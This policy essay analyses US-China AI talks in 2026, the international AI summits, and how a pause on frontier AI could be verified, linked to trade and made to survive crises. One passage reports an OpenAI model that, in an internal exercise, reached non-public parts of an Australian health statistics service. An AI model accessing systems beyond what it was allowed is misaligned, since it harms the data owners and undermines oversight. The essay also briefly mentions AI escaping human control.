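The United States and China held no publicly known official talks on AI in 2025, when their trade conflict was at its worst. The subject came back in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times in seven months.

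AI had a small part in the first summit, in Beijing in May. Neither government's account of the meeting mentioned technology, and the leaders discussed AI only lightly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Chinese commentators saw the summit as more important for AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits it with moving AI into a more pragmatic setting. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the summit's less visible achievement was to begin building institutions to handle the two countries' vulnerability to each other. That judgement looks reasonable, because by September the two governments had a named AI dialogue.

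They prepared it as part of their trade negotiations. On September 20 Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic consultations, and the same teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. Giving AI to the trade negotiators brings the subject closer to the two presidents but also makes it easier to use as a bargaining chip.

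Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Each government published its own list of results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each. The passages match closely, and both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In the Chinese text, the next exchange "will occur in November 2026", but the White House wrote "by November 2026".

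The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government kept using "AI" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The difference is probably harmless as long as American officials use SI for all AI, but it would matter if either government later argued that the channel covered only machines far more capable than people.

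The Chinese list also included a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries "as soon as possible". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders' personal ties.

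### Did the November dialogue take place?

On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue's first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

Bessent gave more detail in a speech on November 10, saying that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's published summary contained no such agenda. A week later, the governments had still not announced a date (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

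The two presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials before the month ended. The dialogue met its first deadline if the presidents' conversation counts as the "next exchange". Otherwise, it seems to have missed the deadline, unless the officials met in private.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

According to the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua reported that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

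The pledge to keep humans involved in military action rests on Bessent's account, and his wording varied. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, but then spoke only of "major" actions and operations, as AsiaOne reports. The wider wording would cover software that chooses a target for a single drone, but the narrower wording probably would not. Armies probably already want such software, so the narrower promise requires much less of them. Bessent also did not say what "involved" means, so the term covers both an officer who has an hour to question a machine's plan and one who approves forty targets in a minute.

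BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed at the summit to set minimum guardrails for managing AI safety, but does not list them. It adds that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Bessent's remarks after the trip. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, and in Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). "Minimum guardrails" may just be a name for the pledge on human involvement, so it would be unwise to count it as a separate agreement.

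| What the two countries agreed | In both governments' accounts? | Can either side check it? | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Yes | No | How far AI may shape the decision |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes, under different names | Yes, by attending | Officials, agenda, dates |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes | Only when someone uses it | Staff, threshold, response |
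| Humans involved in major military action (November 2026) | No, only in Bessent's | No | "Major" and "involved" |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | No | No | Everything |

None of these agreements is legally binding, and no inspectors verify compliance. Trump and Xi could close some of these gaps in mid-December, when they expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami. But they already have to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and the trade truce that expires in January. As of early December, neither government had promised a result on AI.

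### Would the incident channel work?

An alert is supposed to keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent gets into the network of a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing think there is a 30 percent chance that Washington sent it on purpose. They expect Washington to send an alert after 90 percent of accidents, and to send a false alert as cover for 10 percent of attacks. If an alert arrives, the chance that this is an attack falls to

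0.3 × 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 5 percent

If no alert arrives, it rises to

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79 percent

Without any channel, it would have stayed at 30 percent. So a channel that both sides expect to work makes silence look much more suspicious, even though a government may be silent only because it doesn't know what has happened. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age. If an allied government can wait three months to find out, Beijing might wait longer. Chatham House points out that regulators mostly depend on the reports and access that AI developers provide voluntarily. A promise between governments to share warnings is of limited use until companies have to warn their own governments.

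A political downturn also makes the alerts less believable. If Beijing initially thinks an attack is 60 percent likely, and expects a false alert in half of all attacks, an alert lowers that estimate only to 45 percent.

The two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what the recipient should do. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could still misread a technical failure as an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks the two countries could begin by exchanging a little non-sensitive technical information. That would at least give staff on both sides some practice using the channel before they need it.

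### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Larger groups of countries have also tried to agree on AI, mainly at a series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but did not commit to stopping or limiting anything.

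Governments then tried to be more specific at Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, separately promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

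The summits' focus then widened from catastrophic risks to include the benefits of AI and who would share in them. Around sixty countries signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, which called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, saying the declaration gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

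More than eighty countries, including all three powers in the table below, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration was voluntary, so the United States could endorse it even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Summit | Main subject of the declaration | United States | China | Britain |
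|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Understanding serious risks | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Common risk thresholds | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access and voluntary cooperation | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The signatures don't measure goodwill. The United States changed its position after a new president took office, not because relations with the other signatories had suddenly worsened. The texts that both it and China signed were also among the least demanding.

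At a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of twenty principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not endorse them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a prisoner's dilemma, since governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind rivals that ignore them. Nine months later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi accepted a similar idea between themselves. A private understanding that each side can interpret in its own way may have been easier to accept than written principles that other countries could cite against them.

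The Council of Europe opened the only legally binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the European Union and the United States signed it immediately, but it does not bind the United States unless the country ratifies it. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. China did not take part in the negotiations.

### The United Nations

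China has consistently said that it wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI. In September 2026 a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position helps Beijing because developing countries have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, and many of them want access to AI more than limits on it. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

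For a time, the United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States joined a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. China refused further arms-control talks that same July.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year, but they may not prescribe policy and cover only non-military uses. Governments planned to hold the first session of the dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and another in New York in 2027.

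The United States no longer supported the panel by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Since the Trump administration objected to a body that can only publish reports, it would be very unlikely to accept one that could inspect laboratories.

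Chatham House regards the lack of enforcement as a general weakness of international institutions, and thinks the UN's search for consensus tends to produce whatever the least willing member will accept. Both criticisms are fair, but a scientific panel can be useful without enforcing anything. The experts who agreed in 1958 on how to detect nuclear tests had no power over governments, but their work gave negotiators something definite to argue about.

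Governments are also cooperating in smaller groups. In mid-November 2026 the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the coming summit, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", but said the two sides remained in contact about the summit, according to China News Service (2026).

### Fear or low cost?

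Washington and Beijing kept discussing AI in 2026 while they fought over chips and minerals. This may be because both governments fear the technology, or because the talks didn't require them to give anything up.

The timing somewhat supports the idea that they are afraid. AI was a minor topic in May. In September, after prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules, the presidents created a dialogue and an incident channel. Bessent wants the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding", and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen also began with security risks. Chatham House argues that durable AI governance may emerge only from a crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse than coordinating. Growing alarm might have a similar but smaller effect, even without a crisis.

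But fear of AI does not necessarily lead governments to cooperate. Bessent's answer to dangerous Chinese models was that American laboratories should stay ahead, which gives China a reason to hurry too. By early December, more than two months after the Washington summit, the two governments had not announced what counts as an incident or who should answer the phone. One would expect them to have settled both if fear of accidents were their main motive.

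The content of the agreements better fits the explanation that the two countries agreed because they had to give up little. Neither has given up a chip, a model or a weapon it is known to have wanted. Chatham House thinks the United States sees no reason to bind its companies internationally when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training methods. Nothing agreed in 2026 tests either judgement. Neither army would gain much by breaking the pledge on human involvement, so it should be easy to keep.

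The AI talks may have continued in 2026 because both leaders were trying to improve the wider relationship that year. Both presidents wanted their summits to succeed, and each hoped for something more valuable than an AI dialogue, such as lower tariffs or a longer truce. The talks demanded little of either side, but that does not explain why they continued. The climate and military talks of 2022 also demanded little, and Beijing stopped them because it lost little by doing so. It had several occasions to stop the AI talks in 2026, including the cut-off of American models in June, the nine-country agreement and the chip rule, but it did not.

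The Geneva talks between the United States and China did not really survive the trade conflict. They had no known successor until after the truce of October 2025, when the worst of the conflict was over. The new arrangements have not yet been through a serious political downturn. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug between the leaders while disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see those disputes, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as tests of the détente.

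Taiwan, the issue that stopped talks in 2022 and 2024, is not among these analysts' tests. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua. Another prominent visit to Taipei or an American arms sale to Taiwan would show whether Beijing now values a channel for AI accidents more than it valued a channel for military accidents.

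## How could an AI agreement be made to survive a crisis?

If a quarrel over Taiwan stopped the AI dialogue, Washington and Beijing could restart it a year later and would have lost little. Suspending a limit on frontier models is riskier, because one side might gain a lead in the meantime. Such a limit would have to last through both kinds of downturn, or at least break down slowly enough for each side to protect itself.

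Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is one of the most detailed proposals for a limit. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They pause in 2035, when models match the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Larsen, who wants the most dangerous stretch of development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A five-year pause would have to outlast at least one American presidential election, and probably a recession or a serious quarrel.

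### How long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because about 81 percent of its progress at first comes from learning what the leader has already worked out, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

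A *breakout* is a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a decisive lead, and the *response window* is the time the other side has to respond before the violation becomes decisive. If the follower breaks out, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

This window shrinks even if both sides comply, because they keep installing chips during the pause to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats in the second year starts with the same models it had on the first day but far more chips. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, a change that comparing the two countries' models alone would not reveal.

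A shorter window requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side does not respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, both countries end up racing. Let p be the chance that they do. Cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

so p has to be at least 32 percent. With a 12-month window, inspectors can achieve this if they would discover a continuing violation after 31 months on average. With a window of 5.7 months, the average has to fall to 15 months, which takes about twice as much monitoring.

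Each country must also think the monitoring is worth paying for. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspectors. At the cost Gan assumes, that budget buys enough monitoring to deter a breakout only while the window is at least 6.9 months long, which it is until month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

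The table shows how other assumptions change the result. The last three rows apply Gan's formulas to conditions that a downturn might bring.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which both sides would support the pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.4 | 25.5 |
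| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never begins |
| Monitoring costs a quarter more | 8.6 | About 12 |
| All spending, on racing and on monitoring, hurts a quarter more | 5.9 | About 23 |
| Control over advanced AI is worth a quarter more | 8.1 | About 14 |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable. The model stops applying at 31.8 months because a breakout could by then no longer succeed before the scheduled restart at the end of Gan's 36-month pause. Support does not fail at that point.

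An economic downturn can shorten or lengthen the pause. If governments cut only the inspection budget, or inspectors become more expensive, the pause ends sooner. But a government that is short of money also saves by not racing, and in this example that saving matters more, so the pause lasts longer. A political downturn that makes each side value control over AI more highly ends the pause almost five months sooner. An AI bust might even help, because the window shrinks more slowly when countries buy fewer chips. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, support for the pause would end in month 10.9.

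These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The example also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it follows from the growth of computing power whatever the payoffs are. How similar the rivals are also matters a great deal. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the assumed cost the pause would never begin.

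The example's standard for deterrence is also low. If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, about two out of three breakouts would succeed. Governments that wanted to catch half of them would have to spend more than 1.5 from the first day, so they would not agree to the pause. Gan's model includes only the money spent on inspections and leaves out the danger to security, which Coe and Vaynman found to be the main obstacle to arms control.

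### What inspectors would check

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country isn't doing more in secret. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would leave small companies and universities alone. They describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Any one layer could be enough if it worked fully, so using several protects against the failure of one.

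*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same material. It favours tracking chips from the few factories that make them over searching for hidden data centres. The table combines the two studies.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, counts and security cameras | Yes, if the host lets them in |
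| Where the chips are, without visiting | Chips that report their own location | No, chips need better security |
| What a data centre is computing | Devices that monitor traffic or power use | No, needs development |
| Whether a training run was as declared | Repeating part of it in a data centre both sides trust | No, nobody has built one |
| Whether a safety test used the right model | Secure hardware that hides the model from the tester | Partly, but it may not resist a determined state |
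| Whether there are undeclared projects | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

Plan A relies on several of these methods. *Introducing Plan A* explains that both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors could visit. Other auditors at the chip factories would make sure that new chips went to these centres too. The United States could then trace at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. If China had ten million chips, as many as 150,000 could remain untraced, which is more than a common training cluster contained in 2026, though a cluster of that size might be too small to matter by the time of the pause. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still quite uncertain about them.

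In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one kind of monitoring device that could fit onto existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. *Introducing Plan A* still gives one to two years for the technology its plan needs. The estimates may not cover exactly the same equipment, but verification does not seem to have come much closer.

This matters in a crisis because the methods available now depend mostly on people, whom a government can easily send home or keep out, as Russia kept out New START's inspectors during the war in Ukraine. Whistleblowers would also be less likely to come forward in a political downturn, when telling a rival about a secret project would look like treason. A sensor already in place could keep recording after the inspectors left, and if the host switched it off, the other side would know immediately. The two countries would therefore benefit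 from installing such devices while relations are good.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Political scientists have compared arms control across 24 technologies, from warships to cyber weapons, and found that two features of a technology matter a great deal. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armies and businesses use it, which determines how much inspectors might learn that is unrelated to the agreement.

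| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits with few obstacles to verification | Warships and aircraft: limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, and satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

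Limits on missiles became easier to verify once missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile numbers, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for their missiles and their civilian space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown much larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

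Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1970s armies and companies were using satellites for many purposes. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the United States could not find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one. Poor relations don't fully explain the failures, because the talks had stalled before the invasion of Afghanistan, and the two countries signed SALT II during the same period.

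AI seems to belong with satellites and cyber weapons. The same chips can train a model for a hospital or an army, and a data centre may hold the secrets of both. The historical evidence is thin, since only five technologies fell into this group, and governments did ban biological weapons, though without inspectors. Still, the comparison gives a better reason for pessimism than the fact that AI has both civilian and military uses, which is true of almost every technology.

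Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the computing power used for military AI only, which would interfere less with civilian research. But inspectors would then have to tell military training from civilian training, which is hard. If the limit applied to every training run above a certain size, inspectors would need to know only how much computing took place, but the limit would also stop large civilian projects.

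Engineers could make AI easier to inspect, much as silos made missiles easier to inspect. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can answer users' questions but cannot contribute efficiently to a large training run. Building these groups would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check the connections without seeing anyone's code.

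### Escape clauses

An AI agreement could have an escape clause, like the safeguard clauses in trade agreements, that lets a government temporarily exceed a limit. But other governments cannot see how much pressure that government is under, so it can always claim an emergency.

*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) argues that when an agreement sets only upper limits on tariffs, an escape clause is worthless if governments give up nothing to use it. Every government would use it all the time, and the higher emergency limit would become the only limit. Suppose a government gains 2 by exceeding a limit in an ordinary year and 8 in a real emergency. If it gives up nothing, it will use the clause in both cases, but if it must give up something worth 5 each time, it will use the clause only in the emergency.

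A government that uses the clause could be required to pay the other party compensation, or to wait before using the clause again. The WTO's safeguard rules, for example, require a wait as long as the previous use. A waiting period suits a downturn better, because a government in a recession may not have the money to pay compensation.

Limits on tariffs are much easier to restore than limits on AI, though. A country that raises a tariff for six months can lower it again, and trade will mostly recover. If it trains a more capable model during those six months, it still has the model afterwards. An escape clause in an AI agreement would therefore be safer for obligations such as paying for inspections or reporting on time than for the limit on training itself, because a government that suspended those obligations would gain little before resuming them.

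### Limits that return or expire automatically

Diplomats call automatic restoration a *snapback*. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, United Nations sanctions on Iran could return without a Security Council vote to reimpose them, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. The clause could change the legal position, but it couldn't make other governments enforce the sanctions.

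An AI agreement could have a suspended limit return on a fixed date unless both sides chose to extend the suspension, so they would not have to negotiate a new agreement while relations were bad. The current truce over chips and rare earths has the opposite default. It lapses and the restrictions return unless both governments renew their promises not to use them. But restoring a limit cannot undo what a country learned during the suspension, and a government that has gained a lead may ignore the date.

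Gan suggests that the parties could instead end a pause early, before the response window gets too short, or make the detection standard stricter over time. A rule that inspectors must discover cheating within ten months might be good enough at the start, but by month 12 it would be too slow, because the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. The drawback of ending early is that the two sides would return to racing on the agreed date even if they were getting on well. They could renew the agreement, but they might have to negotiate that during a downturn.

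### One package or separate agreements?

Linking an AI agreement to another agreement can strengthen it by giving each side more to lose. Suppose the AI agreement offers future gains worth 12 and cheating on it gains 10, while a trade agreement offers future gains worth 20 and cheating on it gains 15. If a breach of either ends both, a government compares 32 from keeping both with 25 from cheating on both. If a breakthrough then raises the gain from cheating on AI to 14, the AI agreement would fail on its own because 14 is more than 12, but the linked agreements survive because 32 is more than 29.

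A trade slump has the opposite effect. If it lowers the future value of trade to 12, the package is worth only 24 and both agreements fail, although a separate AI agreement would have survived. Linkage therefore protects an AI agreement from shocks in AI but exposes it to shocks in trade. In the nuclear talks, keeping issues separate helped Washington and Moscow write the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War, while linkage helped prevent SALT II from being ratified.

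The two governments could also link AI and trade in one direction only, so that a breach of the AI agreement would lead to trade penalties but a trade quarrel would not suspend the AI limits. This looks like the best choice for surviving a crisis, although nothing would force an angry government to respect the distinction. The present AI dialogue is not well protected from trade quarrels, because the trade negotiators run it.

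### Chips as a reward and a penalty

Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors could verify how a buyer uses its chips, the United States could replace some of its export bans with conditions on use. American companies could then sell more chips, and China would have a reason to accept inspections.

In Gan's model, a follower with more chips catches up faster, so giving it chips in this exchange would leave less time to respond to a breakout. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as export controls might, would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while giving the follower as much computing power as the leader would cut that time to 4.4 months. The United States would therefore weaken the agreement by offering chips in return for it, unless the chips stayed where inspectors could monitor them and the monitoring kept working.

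Beijing may not want access to American chips as a reward for keeping an agreement, because it is trying to stop depending on them. In 2026 it restricted imports of H200 chips that Washington had already approved for export, so that Chinese companies would buy from domestic suppliers.

Cutting off chips is also a slow penalty. If a cut-off slowed the growth of a cheater's computing power from 100 to 50 percent a year, then after 6.9 months, the shortest workable window in Gan's main example, the cheater would have only 15 percent less computing power than it would have had without the cut-off. Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, so the cheater's research would slow by about 8 percent. That would hardly matter to a cheater about to gain a decisive lead.

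Trade penalties have a more general weakness in a downturn, because a government can withhold only trade that still exists. If a quarrel has already stopped 60 percent of trade with a rival, stopping the rest would do only about 40 percent as much damage as stopping all of it. A downturn can also make the threat less believable, since after an AI bust Washington would be reluctant to close another market to struggling American companies. The penalty is strongest when trade is growing and relations are good, which is when the parties are least likely to need it.

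A penalty such as a halt to rare earth exports could still hurt within weeks, but it would punish a government that wants normal trade more than one that expects its new AI models to make up for the loss.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely less on promises and more on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it or escape human control. It would first spy on the project, then interfere with it secretly, then attack it openly with cyberweapons, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Each state therefore has reason to expect a bid for dominance to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

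MAIM's great advantage is that it doesn't require a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation, because big data centres are vulnerable and burying them would add years and enormous costs. They dismiss a moratorium without verification as toothless, since armed forces want the abilities it would forbid.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think the stalemate would last on its own. States would have to tell each other what would provoke an attack, build large data centres far from cities, and keep chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. They would also need to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, which might one day use AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. Deterrence by sabotage therefore still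 needs much of the verification that an agreement does. Plan A, in turn, adds deterrence to an agreement by placing each country's newest computers where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed.

One objection is that the deterrent may be temporary. Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that technological progress can erode deterrence, for instance if dangerous models needed less computing power and no longer depended on a few large, visible sites. The threshold is also much vaguer than in nuclear deterrence, because two governments could honestly disagree about whether a training run is a bid for dominance, whereas a missile attack is unmistakable.

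MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to deter rivals, and it looks especially fragile in a political downturn. Each side would be quicker to see a rival's project as a threat and to blame an ordinary power failure on sabotage. A breakdown would also be more dangerous than the collapse of an agreement, which leaves both sides without inspectors or limits. If MAIM breaks down, one side attacks the other's infrastructure, and the crisis may become a war. But a government with no agreement might face the same danger anyway, without a shared understanding of what would provoke an attack.

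### The case against a binding agreement now

Fujimoto and Benz, who want arms control for military AI, concede that the time for it "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They add that negotiations are slow and AI changes quickly, so a treaty could be out of date before anyone signed it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose limits on training and a ban on dangerous research. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that the political will does not exist and that better methods of building AI could make it less effective.

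Others don't want an agreement at all. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development dismissed Plan A because they reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Fujimoto and Benz cite critics of arms control in general, who argue that it exposes weaknesses to an enemy or makes war more likely by upsetting a balance of power that had kept the peace.

Another common complaint about Plan A is that tracking every advanced chip would create a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds that the tracking is meant to make the deal "trustless", so that neither government has to rely on the other's good faith. The strongest version of the complaint seems exaggerated, because chips in large data centres are very different from people's private computers. Baker and colleagues still warn that unrestrained verification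 could leak secrets and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into the chips.

People who doubt the danger have a good reason to reject a costly pause. In Gan's main example, a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but Gan also tests lower and higher risks. At 25 percent, cooperation would prevent too little harm to justify the cost of monitoring, and support would end almost immediately, in month 0.1. Halving that cost would extend support only to month 5.3.

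Greater danger only partly solves the problem. At 75 percent, the leader would at first rather stay paused than answer a breakout by restarting such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be less deadly and the threat would become credible, but by month 10.4 the monitoring would again cost too much. Two governments that both feared AI would still need some other protection for the first six months of the pause.

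Fujimoto and Benz see confidence-building measures as a useful interim step, because they reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. The planned channel for AI incidents is one example. Governments can also test verification equipment before they agree on what to verify. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and paying experts to attack the designs, so that negotiators will have more than "a few nascent options" when they need them. The test-ban negotiators finished quickly in 1963 because they had years of work to draw on. If an AI accident frightened the US and Chinese governments this winter, they would have a few research designs for monitoring equipment and an incident channel with no announced staff.
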